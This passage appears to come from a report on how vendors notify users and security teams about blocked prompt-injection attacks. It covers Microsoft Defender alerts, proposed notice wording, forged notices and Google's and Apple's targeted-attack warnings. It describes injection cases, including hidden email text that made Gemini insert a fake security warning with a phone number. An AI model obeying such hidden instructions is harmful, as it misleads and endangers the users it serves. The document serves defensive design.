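The settings matter because developers can choose not to block attacks. Microsoft lets them set Prompt Shields either to block flagged input or only to annotate it, which labels the input and passes it to the model. The results record separately whether Prompt Shields detected an attack and whether it filtered out the input. Microsoft suggests annotation as a remedy for false alarms, so an attempt may go unblocked because the developer chose that setting.

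Giving both alerts the same severity may seem odd, since an unblocked attempt could have succeeded. One possible justification, which applies only to low-confidence detections, is that they are more likely to be false alarms, and this offsets the greater potential harm. It doesn't cover attempts that the classifier flagged confidently but let through because the customer had turned blocking off. Microsoft uses the same alert for both situations, so staff have to check the settings before they can tell how serious an alert is.

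Hadidi (2025), in *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, recommends the same measures whether or not the attempt was blocked, including further testing and tighter limits on what the AI system can do. These measures should make another attack less likely to succeed. But after an unblocked attempt, staff should first find out what the model did next and whether that affected anyone.

Both of these alerts concern direct attacks, so the person who typed the prompt is a suspect. An organization may have good reason not to tell that person what its security team has seen, but it has much less reason to keep quiet about an indirect attack.

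Microsoft has another alert for instructions hidden in invisible characters, a technique it usually associates with indirect injection. Its documentation rates this alert high severity, although Hadidi listed it as medium in December 2025. If staff know which user was involved, Hadidi advises them to review that person's access and check their device and accounts for signs of compromise. Hadidi also notes that the user may have innocently pasted text containing the hidden characters. An employee could therefore be investigated because of an attack they know nothing about.

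Administrators can see patterns that individual users can't, but until October 2025 security teams couldn't see the injections that Microsoft 365 Copilot was stopping. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) explains that Defender now records these injections and, when one is in a shared file, includes a reference to that file. Nakibly argues that staff need to follow an attacker's behavior across the organization because a determined attacker will keep trying. If the same file has reached forty employees, an administrator can deal with it once instead of leaving each employee to respond to a separate notice alone.

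Defender raises an alert only when an attempt comes from a user, internet address or session already flagged as risky. Staff can find other attempts if they search the activity records.

Organizations also receive far more alerts than any one user would. If a company has 5,000 employees whose assistants each read 100 items a day, the assistants read 500,000 items a day. Under the earlier assumption that 100 items in a million are malicious, 50 of those are malicious, and a classifier that catches 95% will find about 48. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless items, it also sends the security team 50 false alarms a day, though each employee would see only about one every 100 days. At 0.5%, it raises 2,500 a day. Microsoft groups related alerts into incidents, which helps when many alerts come from the same campaign.

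An alert may also fail to arrive. *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts* (Bansal, 2026) describes sending known jailbreak prompts to a customer's own system. Prompt Shields blocked them, but no alerts had appeared after several days of testing. This is one customer's report, and a setup mistake may have been the cause. Still, blocking and alerting can fail separately, so organizations should test both.

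The biggest weakness of relying on an administrator is that the affected employee may hear nothing. When Microsoft introduced its email filter for prompt injections, it recommended that organizations tell their security and help desk staff about the new category, and it explained how administrators can report false alarms and make exceptions. The recommendations don't mention telling employees. If the filter wrongly quarantines an email, the intended recipient may have to contact the help desk, and would first need to suspect that the email existed.

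Detailed alerts also reduce employees' privacy. Hadidi notes that Defender gives security teams evidence from prompts, and employees may ask an assistant things they would not want their employer to read. An alert about a malicious file usually needs to include the file and the blocked action, but the rest of the conversation is much less necessary.

### Telling the user and the administrator together

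Some of Microsoft's newer protections notify both. Defender can inspect AI agents running on a Windows computer, including Claude Code, at points where outside software can examine the user's prompt, a tool call about to run, or the result a tool has returned. Microsoft released this protection as a preview and has since made it generally available on Windows.

When Defender blocks an action, the user sees a message in the agent's window. Microsoft says the message shows what Defender blocked and why, and confirms that the action did not run. A Windows notification also appears, in case the user is looking at something else. The device keeps a record that the user can open later, and the security team gets an alert with more technical detail.

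This message comes from security software outside the agent, so it does not depend on the model reporting the attack. It also gives the user more information than Gemini's banners do, which shows that a fixed message can be specific if the software displaying it has the details.

The arrangement works less well during a trial. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, in which Defender records a detection but lets the action continue, and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks. Microsoft describes user notifications only for block mode. In audit mode, an attack could succeed without the user knowing, while the security team sees only an "informational" alert. In block mode, the same attack could produce a critical alert even though Defender stopped it. Someone should read the audit alerts every day and contact users whose agents may have carried out an attacker's instruction.

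A combined system can still send the wrong message. Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building agents with little programming. When Defender blocks a suspicious action by one of these agents, Microsoft notifies the user "that their message was blocked" and creates an alert for administrators. If the instruction behind the action came from an outside document, the user may try rephrasing a harmless message when the problem is the document.

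### Comparing the channels

The table compares the four channels as these vendors use them.

| Channel | What it can tell someone | When it appears | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message, such as Gemini's banner | That the product blocked or excluded something | With the answer, or in place of it | The user | Too vague to act on unless the software adds details |
| Assistant's own words, as in Claude Code | Which item was suspicious and what it asked for | During the task, if the model recognizes the attack | Whoever reads the conversation | Attackers can distort or suppress it |
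| Dialog before an action, such as ChatGPT's link warning | Which address the assistant wants to open and what the user could lose | Before the action | The user | Appears for harmless actions and can't confirm an attack |
| Administrator alert, such as Defender's | Which file or account was involved and whether there were related attempts | After detection, whether or not a block followed | Security staff | The affected user may hear nothing |

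When a blocked attack changed the answer a user received, the fixed message is the best starting point. It reaches the person who needs to know, and the attacker doesn't control whether it appears. Its vagueness is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, because the software already has a record of what it removed.

### A combination for the twelve-email example

In the original example, a classifier removes the twelfth email before the assistant reads it. The product should show a fixed message beside the summary, with a link to the removed email. It can build the link from its own record of the mailbox, without repeating anything the attacker wrote.

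The assistant should support this notice without being responsible for it. The software can tell the assistant that it has received only eleven of the twelve emails, so that it doesn't claim to have summarized them all. If the user asks about the missing email, the assistant can refer them to the notice. It should not read the email to explain what was wrong, because that would give the attacker another chance to influence the assistant. The user gets a less detailed explanation but can still see which email is missing.

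No dialog is necessary, because the assistant never tried to do anything risky. If the classifier had missed the instruction and the assistant had tried to forward the reset messages, the product should have stopped it or asked for confirmation. A confirmation request should show the messages and the destination address, taken from the pending action. The assistant's explanation for forwarding them is the least reliable information available at that point.

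For a work account, an administrator should also get an alert. The alert should identify the email, so that staff can look for copies in other mailboxes, and record whether the user has received a notice. Staff can then contact anyone who hasn't, starting with people whose assistants read a copy that no defense blocked. Ten copies of the email should produce one incident for the security team, even if ten employees each see a notice beside their own summary.

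A private account has no security team, so the user should be able to find the same event in a log. The fixed message remains the main notice in both cases. An organization might reasonably alert only the administrator if it suspects that the user is the attacker, but nothing in this example suggests that, since the user only asked for a summary of their email.

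## Writing the notice

Gemini's message for a partial block, "Some content was excluded for security reasons", omits nearly everything the user needs. Breach notices usually bury the useful advice in pages of text. A notice of a blocked attack can include what the user needs and still be short, because the vendor has only a few facts to report.

### What research on breach notices has found

Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, analyzed a random sample of 161 data breach notices that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018. The sample came from a public database kept by Maryland's attorney general. On a standard readability score, 97% of the notices were difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median length was 1,575 words, which takes about six minutes to read, and the median number of recommended actions was eight. The notices usually gave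 little guidance on which action to take first. Almost three-quarters listed a credit freeze, a strong protection against identity theft, among many other options in an appendix.

The notices also made the risk hard to judge. Companies used words such as "may" or "likely" in 70% of them, which could leave readers unsure whether the breach had affected them. In 40%, companies wrote that they had no evidence of misuse, and Zou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake this for evidence that there is no risk. The study examined only the notices, so it can't show how much clearer wording would change what readers do.

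In a later experiment, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) showed 1,386 people real breaches that had exposed their passwords and recommended changing those passwords (*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*). Participants who also read about the possible harm were 1.48 times more likely to say they intended to change the password. Those who read about the harm and received instructions were 1.54 times more likely to report having changed it. Both effects were small. Some participants couldn't follow the advice because they had forgotten the old password or found they had no account on the site.

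Breach notices have since become less informative. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 70% of notices in 2025 gave no information about the attack, up from 45% in 2023. In the first half of 2026 the figure was 76%, according to the nonprofit's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

Short sentences, an explanation of what happened and clear instructions should all help in a notice of a blocked attack too. The descriptions of possible harm are less suitable, because they are meant to make people act, and after a blocked attack there is often nothing to do. In their 2019 study, Zou and colleagues prefer overstating the risk of a breach to understating it, partly because most precautions are free. That reasoning doesn't apply when the user has no precautions to take.

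### What to tell the user

A complete notice covers eight things:

1. what is missing from the answer
2. which email or file the vendor left out
3. what someone seems to have attempted, in plain words
4. whether the defense stopped it
5. how sure the vendor is
6. what the user should do now, even if that is nothing
7. how to report a mistake
8. a reference number for support

In the twelve-email example, the product could display this panel beside the summary:

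> **One email is missing from this summary**
>
> We left out an email that arrived today at 9:14 a.m. because it seems to contain instructions written for your AI assistant. You may not be able to see them. The assistant did not read this email when it wrote the summary.
>
> If you don't recognize the email, you don't need to do anything. If you were expecting it, check with the sender before using its links or attachments. Use contact details you already have, because someone may have taken over the sender's account.
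>
> We sometimes leave out harmless emails by mistake.
>
> [Show in inbox] [Report a mistake] [Learn more]
>
> Reference: 7KM-42P

The heading is about the missing email rather than the attack, because the email is missing even if the classifier was wrong. Gemini's phrase "some content" could mean one email or ten.

The notice can safely identify the email by its arrival time, which comes from the vendor's mail server. The sender's name and subject line are riskier because the attacker may have written both. If the subject line were a fake warning with a phone number, the vendor would be displaying it inside its own security notice. "Show in inbox" should highlight the email without opening it. File names can also contain an attacker's text, so the product can highlight a file in its folder instead of naming it.

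The panel doesn't use the term "prompt injection". The linguist Sky Marsen and the computer scientist Robert Biddle tested terms such as "phishing" and "trojan" against literal descriptions of the same incidents. Flinders University's *Understand ‘phishing’?* (2026) reports that people understood the literal versions significantly better, although readers of both versions made important errors. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities respond to common security and privacy messages, and some thought website "cookies" meant the food. "Injection" also has an everyday meaning that doesn't help explain the attack.

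The panel also doesn't describe what the hidden instructions asked for, because a classifier can label an email as malicious without identifying the request. The notice can be more specific if the product stopped an action. For example, if the assistant had tried to forward the reset messages, the notice could read: "Your assistant tried to forward three password-reset emails to an address you have never used. We stopped it before it sent anything."

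The vendor reports that the defense worked by stating in the panel that the assistant did not read the email. "Blocked" would be accurate, but many people would take it to mean "you are safe", which the vendor can't promise. The email is still in the inbox, and the classifier may have missed an attack in one of the other eleven emails. The statement covers only one email and one summary, and the vendor can confirm it from its own records.

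"Seems" shows the user that the vendor isn't certain. The 2019 study advises companies to avoid hedging, mainly because some hedges hid whether a breach had affected the reader. Here the user knows that an email is missing, and only the reason is in doubt. The strength of the hedge should depend on the precision the vendor has measured. The panel's wording is fair if 90% of flagged emails are real attacks. If only 2% are, the vendor should call the email "suspicious" and add that most emails left out for this reason are harmless.

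Many users won't need to do anything, and the vendor should tell them so. Johnson and colleagues found that participants who were unsure what would happen next hesitated, avoided the decision, explored to find out, or asked for help. Without any instruction, a careful user might spend the evening changing passwords unnecessarily.

The panel includes advice about the sender because the sender may be another victim, such as a colleague whose account an attacker has taken over. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) points out that one compromised account at a newsletter or a customer-service system could reach thousands of people. A reply might go to the attacker, so the panel recommends contacting the sender through details the user already has. It also describes the email as suspicious without accusing the named sender, who did nothing wrong if the block was a false alarm.

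One button is enough for reporting mistakes. Google's users have to choose between separate ways of reporting, but the product can identify what it left out and send the report to the right place. Johnson and colleagues recommend making the result of each action clear, so the button should open a short explanation before it sends anything. Otherwise, someone who presses "Report a mistake" might expect the missing email to appear in the summary.

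The reference number lets support staff find the event without asking the user to describe it. The security company CrowdStrike includes one, with a copy button, in the banner its browser software shows after blocking a prompt. The example in its documentation is 36 characters long, fine for pasting into a support form but tedious to read out over the phone. Six characters should be enough if support staff can also look up the user's account.

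### One line and a help page

On a phone, or in a narrow sidebar, the panel may not fit. The product could start with one line instead:

> This summary covers 11 of your 12 new emails. One looked suspicious, so we left it out. [Details]

This is longer than Gemini's message, but the user learns how much is missing without counting. "We left it out" replaces "was excluded" because it is plainer and shows who made the decision. "Looked suspicious" is still vague, but it presents the block as a judgment that could be wrong, while "for security reasons" gives the user nothing to question. The advice, the reporting button and the reference number move to the panel that opens from "Details", but a user who reads only this line still knows the summary is incomplete.

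The help page has room to explain the attack and the limits of the defense:

> We left an email out of your summary because it may contain instructions written for AI assistants. The sender may have hidden them, for example in white text on a white background. An assistant that followed them could share your information or give you a misleading summary. We check emails before your assistant reads them, but we can't be certain that this one was an attack. We also miss some attacks, so don't assume that your other emails are safe. The email is still in your mailbox, and if you don't recognize it, you can delete it or leave it alone. You don't need to change your passwords just because we left it out, but if you have already entered a password on a page it linked to, change that password now. If you know the sender, ask about the email by phone or in person, and don't reply to it. If you think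 we made a mistake, choose "Report a mistake" beside the summary to send us a copy of the email to review. This doesn't add the email to your summary, so open it in your inbox if you need it now. To check that a notice is real, open your account settings yourself and look under "Security history", where every real notice is listed. Our notices never ask for a password, a payment or a phone call.

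Google's help page defines prompt injection as an attempt to get "an unintended or harmful response" from an AI tool. The replacement describes what is in the email and what could happen, which is easier to picture. It also separates people who only received the email from people who acted on it and may need to take urgent steps.

Most of the headings differ from those in breach notices. California's breach notice template uses headings such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved", and Zou and colleagues found that companies widely followed it even in letters filed in Maryland. These familiar headings would help readers navigate the notice, but "What Information Was Involved" implies that an attacker obtained information.

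The panel is about 110 words long, close to the shorter messages tested in *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann, 2025). In that study, 130 people each rated 30 AI-written security messages on how much they liked and understood them and how motivated they felt to act. Messages of intermediate difficulty, which asked for things like installing updates or changing a Wi-Fi password, scored best at every level of technical skill. The simplest messages scored better when they were longer, which suggests that plain wording shouldn't be too brief. But the incidents were imaginary, and about two-thirds of the participants considered themselves above average in technical skill. These results support using more than a few words in the panel, but they don't establish its exact length.

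A user may also open the notice from the log days later. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) reports on 229 people who received a message about a new login to an account. Most realized that a login had taken place, but many did not understand what might have caused the message. The study suggests adding a section that explains why the message arrived. In Johnson and colleagues' study, two participants dismissed a login alert as spam because they had just finished a task about spam. The panel already has the right context when it appears beside the summary, but in the log it should begin with the request, for example "You asked for a summary of 12 new emails on Tuesday at 9:30 a.m."

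### Forged notices

Once users expect security notices from their assistant, attackers can fake them. Figueroa describes a demonstration from July 2025 in which hidden text in an email made Gemini add a false security warning to its summary of the message. The warning appeared to come from Google and gave a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter that checks for either would have found nothing. An attacker could just as easily fake a notice of a blocked attack, with a "Learn more" link to a page that steals passwords.

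The best protection is to display real notices where an attacker can't write. Web browsers have had this problem for years. *The Line of Death* (2017) explains that anyone who fully controls part of a screen can imitate the application's own messages there. The browser usually controls the top of its window and the website controls the area below, so a user can trust a message only if it is above the dividing line. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance from the project behind Chrome, adds that a trustworthy message may also be attached to the line or overlap it, since a website can't draw across it.

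An injection can influence what an assistant writes, so everything in the answer should be treated as untrusted. The product should therefore display its notice in the interface around the answer and prevent the model from producing colored banners or buttons that resemble it. The notice stays trustworthy only if it contains no text from the email, which is another reason to leave out the subject line.

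This is also a reason not to have the assistant report attacks in its own words. Figueroa advises organizations to teach users that Gemini's summaries are not authoritative security alerts. Users will find that hard to learn if the assistant regularly issues real alerts in the same place. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which may flag an injection in the conversation, would be safer if the product also displayed a matching notice outside it.

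Figueroa also suggests scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, then flagging or removing them. A summary of a genuine bank email could contain all three, so labeling such text as a quotation from the email would be less disruptive than deleting it. The label would still show the user that the vendor didn't write the text.

The second protection is to never use a notice to request a password, a payment, a download or a phone call. Its buttons should open only pages inside the product. Users can then treat any notice that makes such a request as fake. The Identity Theft Resource Center has a similar rule. A banner on its website tells people to ignore any contact in its name that they didn't initiate, because it is a scam. Such a rule works only if it has no exceptions. If a user should change a password after a near miss, the notice should tell them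 to open their account settings themselves, without providing a sign-in link.

Neither protection is enough if the attacker controls software on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* reports that the security company SquareX built malicious browser extensions that imitate an AI assistant's sidebar. A fake sidebar can show a convincing notice attached to a fake frame. The notice can include a made-up reference number, so a number alone doesn't prove that a notice is real.

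Users therefore need a separate place to check whether a notice is real, as Apple provides for its spyware warnings. For a blocked attack, this can be the "Security history" page described in the help text. Users should reach it through their account settings rather than through the notice, since a forged notice could link to a forged history. An extension that can imitate a sidebar may also be able to alter web pages, so checking on another device is safer. The product must record each event before it displays the notice. Otherwise, a user who checks quickly could find nothing and conclude that a real notice is fake.

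Few people will check the history to verify a notice about one missing email, and most won't need to. The check matters more when a notice includes a request, which is also when a forgery could do the most damage.

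## Warning people whom a capable attacker has singled out

Suppose the user in the twelve-email example is a journalist, and the vendor's investigators connect the twelfth email to a group that works for a government. The panel beside the summary would still explain the missing email, but it wouldn't prepare the journalist for further attacks. An attacker who wants this journalist's sources will probably try again by another route, whereas a criminal who sends one injection to thousands of mailboxes loses little when a few attempts fail.

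Gidwani (2020), in *Identifying vulnerabilities and protecting you from phishing*, reports that of the accounts Google warned in 2019, attackers targeted one in five more than once. If the first attempt failed, they tried another lure or another account, or tried to compromise an associate of the target. Some sent several harmless emails to build rapport before sending a malicious attachment.

Capable attackers also find ways around standard precautions. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) describes an attack on Keir Giles, an expert on Russian military operations. Someone posing as a US State Department employee convinced Giles to create and send app-specific passwords, which open an email account without the second login step. Google spotted and blocked the attack, attributed it to a Russian state-backed operator, and published the method in June 2025. *What's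 in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) adds that by the end of that month the same operator was trying similar lures on other academics, critics of Russia and journalists.

A targeted-attack warning tells a person that a capable attacker, such as a state or a spyware operator, has singled them out. It is useful even if the attack failed, because it prepares them for the next attempt. Google and Apple run the best-known warning programs.

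### Google's warnings about government-backed attackers

Google's program began with a 2012 blog post, *Security warnings for suspected state-sponsored attacks*, in which the company said it had a duty to notify users about attacks and potential attacks. Google explained that a warning did not necessarily mean anyone had hijacked the account. It told recipients to choose a unique password, turn on two-step verification and update their software.

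Law & Crime reproduced a later version, headed "Government-backed attackers may be trying to steal your password". In it, Google admits that the warning may be a false alarm and declines to reveal what prompted it. Google recommends protections based on the account's current settings, so recipients don't have to read advice they have already followed.

Google sends these warnings even when it has blocked the attempt (Huntley, 2018, *A reminder about government-backed phishing*). In October 2021 it warned about 14,000 people about phishing emails from APT28, a Russian government hacking group, although Gmail had sent all the emails to spam. Vice's *Google Blocked Russian Government Phishing Emails Targeting 14,000 Users* quotes Huntley's explanation that the warning mostly tells people they are "a potential target for the next attack". Gmail blocks ordinary phishing without notifying the recipient,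 but Google warned these people because of who had sent the emails.

Google sends the warnings in batches, not at the moment of detection, so that attackers can't track its defenses. On its help page *Government-backed attackers may be trying to steal your password*, the company tells recipients only that the attempt probably happened within about the last month.

Google never names the suspected government in a warning, and it points out that different recipients may have different attackers. But it has named attackers publicly. It named APT28 in 2021, and Google's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, US* names APT42 and mentions that the targets were warned. Recipients who follow the news can therefore guess who was responsible, but they may guess wrong. In the October 2021 batch, for example, APT28's campaign accounted for 86% of the warnings, and more than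 2,000 were about other attackers.

Workplace administrators get an alert too. Google's *Government-backed attack alerts* advises them to reset the password of any account with suspicious activity, enroll the user in two-step verification, and ask the user to take further steps. It repeats that the alert may be a false alarm.

Google has published counts only occasionally:

| Period | Warnings | What Google added |
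|---|---|---|
| July to September 2019 | More than 12,000 | They went to 149 countries, and over 90% of recipients were targets of emails meant to steal passwords or other login details |
| All of 2019 | Almost 40,000 | Nearly 25% fewer than in 2018 |
| 2021, up to October | Over 50,000 | Nearly 33% more than at the same point in 2020 |
| December 2025 | Several hundred accounts | All known targets of one spyware company's customers since 2023 |

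The first row comes from Huntley's *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (2019), the second from Gidwani, and the third from Google's *Countering threats from Iran* (2021). The last figure comes from a Google post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025). It covers a single batch, and Google does not seem to have published a yearly total since 2021.

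These counts are a poor measure of danger. The rise in 2021 was about 12,000 warnings, fewer than the 14,000 from a single APT28 campaign. Gidwani attributes part of the fall in 2019 to better protections, which had slowed attackers, but a fall could also mean that Google was missing more attacks.

### Apple's spyware notifications

Apple's program warns people targeted by mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell, often only to governments. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Apple says these attacks cost millions of dollars and target very few people, often journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Apple has sent notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in over 150 countries.

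Apple calls the notifications "high-confidence alerts" but concedes that its investigations can never be certain. It won't explain what triggers an alert, because that could help attackers avoid detection, and it doesn't attribute the attacks to anyone. Recipients do learn what kind of attack to worry about and, in the newest version of the alert, which device the attack targeted.

Until recently, recipients could easily overlook Apple's spyware warning, which arrived by email and as a banner on their Apple Account page. In August 2026 Apple added alerts on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings. Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026) gives the new text, which begins, "Apple detected a mercenary spyware attack targeted at your iPhone."

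The August round reached 110 countries. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Canadian watchdog Citizen Lab, called the scale and geographic diversity of public posts about it "pretty unprecedented" in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further round in 99 countries at the end of October. Apple publishes the number of countries but not the number of people, so nobody outside the company can tell how much larger the August round was.

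Scott-Railton told Smalley that the more visible alerts seem to be working, judging by how many targets have come forward. That is encouraging, but a larger round of alerts would also produce more public posts, even if they were no more effective than before.

### Checking a warning and getting help

People targeted by states are also likely to receive convincing fake warnings. Huntley's 2019 post shows a phishing email that posed as a security alert from "Goolge". Apple therefore promises that its notifications will never ask anyone to click a link, open a file, install an app, or give a password or verification code by email or phone. Recipients can check a notification by signing in to their Apple Account page, where a genuine one appears at the top.

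Apple recommends Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features attackers could exploit. Citizen Lab reports that Apple has not seen anyone hack a device while the mode was on. Google recommends its Advanced Protection Program, which requires stronger sign-in methods such as physical security keys. In 2020 Gidwani wrote that Google had not seen an attacker successfully phish anyone in the program, even after repeated attempts. Both records cover only the attacks the companies know about.

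Recipients can't tell from settings whether an attack has already succeeded. Apple strongly suggests that they get expert help and refers them to the Digital Security Helpline, which the nonprofit Access Now runs around the clock. Access Now compares a notification to a fire alarm, which draws attention to a possible danger but doesn't replace the fire brigade.

Experts start an investigation by saving evidence, because a phone overwrites data every minute it stays on. They then search system files, logs and records of running programs for traces of spyware, while trying to see as little private material as possible. If they find traces, they compare the dates with events in the person's life, such as travel or sensitive work, and may ask another organization to check their conclusions. Access Now advises people to consult a lawyer before they report an attack to the authorities, because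 reporting it may not be safe.

Access Now's helpline doesn't know what prompted Apple's notification, and it has limited capacity. Gizmodo's *Apple Is Sending Out a Huge Wave of Spyware Warnings* reports that Access Now received a record number of requests after the August 2026 round. Amnesty International's Security Lab, which offers similar help, warns that it may be unable to answer requests that don't clearly come from civil society, so a soldier or a company executive may have to find help elsewhere. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* reports that at least one recipient in August was a Ukrainian soldier.

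### What investigators found on recipients' phones

After earlier rounds of Apple's notifications, Amnesty International's Security Lab, Access Now and Citizen Lab examined phones belonging to people who had received them. Amnesty reports that many of these tests confirmed that attackers had targeted and compromised the phone. The confirmed cases include attacks with Pegasus and other spyware on people in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia.

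These findings are good evidence that many of Apple's notifications are correct. They don't establish what share are correct, because Amnesty doesn't say how many phones it tested or how many were clean. They also show that some recipients had lost data before Apple notified them. A notification can therefore follow either a blocked attack or a successful one, and the recipient can't tell which from the message.

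The newest cases are less clear. Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who verified several notifications from the latest round, told Smalley that the logs had so far shown no signs of compromise that could confirm who was responsible. The attacks may have failed, the spyware may have hidden its traces, or Apple may have been mistaken. For the same reason, Access Now warns that a clean result doesn't prove a phone is safe.

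A notification can also help people who never received one, because investigating the recipient's phone can lead to other victims. Scott-Railton argues in New India Abroad's *Apple, Google send new round of cyber threat notifications to users* that notifications make things harder for spies by alerting their victims, and are often the first step toward holding someone accountable.

### Criticism of unexplained warnings

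When Google announced its warning program in 2012, the security writer Graham Cluley thought it a shame that the company would not give recipients some indication of why they were being warned, which would make the warning more helpful to someone frightened by it. After Google sent a batch of warnings in 2016, SecurityWeek's *Google Warns Users of Recent State-sponsored Attacks* raised the same complaint, pointing out that the warnings could be a month late, offered no evidence about the attacker, and did not make clear whether the attack had failed.

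Recipients guess at what the warnings leave out. In 2016, many people assumed the attackers were the Russian groups linked to attacks on the US Democrats, but one recipient was the Hong Kong activist Joshua Wong. In Apple's latest round of notifications, the Lebanese filmmaker Radwan Mortada noticed that his came days after the release of an investigative documentary he had directed. He told Smalley that Israeli soldiers had blown up his family home after the release. He had no concrete evidence linking the destruction of his home to the spyware attack, but he thought the timing of these events in relation to his work raised serious questions. He also worried about the safety of his sources.

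Some people who receive a warning can't think of any reason an attacker would target them. A US tech worker who received a Google warning in October 2021 told Vice, "I'm a nobody". People who react like this may dismiss a correct warning. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that journalists and professors who neglect basic precautions do so because they think they aren't important enough to target.

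Repeated warnings can also come to seem normal. Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey, called his latest warning, the third in 2026, a "badge of honour". A fourth would probably add little unless it contained something new.

Google and Apple have a reason to keep their detection methods secret, whether or not the secrecy works, but that reason doesn't apply to everything recipients want to know. A company could often tell recipients whether it stopped the attempts it found, which account or device they targeted, and whether they had continued since the last warning. Those facts would help recipients decide what to do without revealing how the company detected the attempts.

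### AI companies offer protection but not warnings

In August 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation praised Apple's notifications and said it hoped more companies would do the same. No AI company appears to have announced a standing program that tells individual users when a capable attacker has targeted them through their assistant. Google comes closest because its warnings cover Google accounts, but it describes them as responses to phishing and malware, not prompt injection.

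Such a warning could recommend protections like those OpenAI has built. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for people at greater risk, including journalists, elected officials and dissidents. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, turns off account recovery by email or text message, and alerts users to each login. These alerts tell users only that someone has signed in, not that a state may be targeting them.

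OpenAI also has a Lockdown Mode, unrelated to Apple's, that deals directly with prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode, live connections to other services, and file downloads. This gives an attacker fewer ways to use an injection to send data out. OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts in June 2026, but users have to decide for themselves that they need it, and the tech worker who thought he was a nobody would have had little reason to turn it on.

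Anthropic learns about some targets because their attackers use its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such targets may not use Claude, so Anthropic might have no account through which to warn them and would have to rely on a partner such as WhatsApp.

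### Designing a warning for an AI assistant

Google's practice of warning people after a blocked attempt is the most useful one to copy. It fits the rule for interrupting users, because someone who learns that an attacker has singled them out can act on it, even if the assistant's answer was complete. Apple's verification method also transfers easily. The "Security history" page can list these warnings, and the vendor should also email them in case the user rarely opens the assistant.

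A prompt injection is weaker evidence of a capable, targeted attacker than mercenary spyware is. Spyware costs so much that finding it suggests a wealthy attacker with a particular target, whereas an injection is a few lines of text that anyone can write or, as Proofpoint found, generate with a cheap subscription. Even a polished injection proves little, since Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. A vendor would need other evidence, such as a server that a known group has used before, or several tailored attempts on one person and their colleagues.

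A classifier alone can't judge whether a capable attacker has singled someone out. If a vendor had 100 million users whose assistants each read 100 items a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless items would raise about a million false alarms a day. In 2019, Google sent an average of about 110 warnings of state-backed attacks a day. Investigators can start from the classifier's flags, but a person should review the case before the vendor tells anyone that a state may be targeting them.

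The usual security advice also needs to change. A strong password and a security key keep an attacker from signing in, but an attacker who uses injection doesn't need to sign in, because the assistant already has access to the user's mailbox. A targeted user should limit what the assistant can read and do by disconnecting the mailbox or turning on a restricted mode. They should still secure the account, since the attacker may try to sign in next.

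Batching works for targeted-attack warnings but not for the ordinary notice, which would be useless a month after the summary. The vendor can send the ordinary notice immediately, without saying who might be responsible, and send the warning later, when its investigators are confident.

Expert help would also work differently than it does for phone spyware, which leaves much of the evidence on the phone. After an injection, much of the evidence is on the vendor's servers, in records of what the assistant read and which actions it attempted. A helpline could learn little from the user's device, so the vendor should preserve those records and let the user download them. The vendor should also agree on arrangements with a helpline before sending a large batch of warnings, and preferably help pay for the extra work.

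In the journalist's case, the warning could read:

> **A capable attacker may be targeting you through your AI assistant.** In the past month, someone sent you content that seems designed to take control of your assistant. We believe they chose you specifically, though we could be wrong. We stopped the attempts we found, but we may have missed others, and the attacker may try again. Open your account settings and turn on restricted mode, which limits what your assistant can read and send. Don't delete suspicious emails, because an expert may need them. Warn anyone whose safety depends on your messages, without using this email account. If you are a journalist, activist or human rights defender, you can contact Access Now's Digital Security Helpline. To check that this warning is real, open your account settings yourself and look under "Security history".

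The ordinary help page allows users to delete suspicious emails, but targeted users are advised to keep them. Most people lose nothing by deleting such an email, but for a targeted user it may be the only copy of the evidence outside the vendor's control. The advice about warning others addresses Mortada's concern, since an assistant that can read a journalist's mailbox can also read what the journalist's sources wrote.

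## Withholding what would help attackers

Google sends its warnings about targeted attacks in batches, and Apple won't explain what triggers its warnings, to keep attackers from learning how the companies detect attacks. The ordinary notice has to arrive with the summary, so a vendor must limit what attackers learn mainly by choosing what to include in the notice.

### How attackers learn from notices

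In a direct attack, the person who typed the malicious prompt also receives the message about the block. If that message quotes the phrase that triggered the block, the attacker can reword the phrase and try again.

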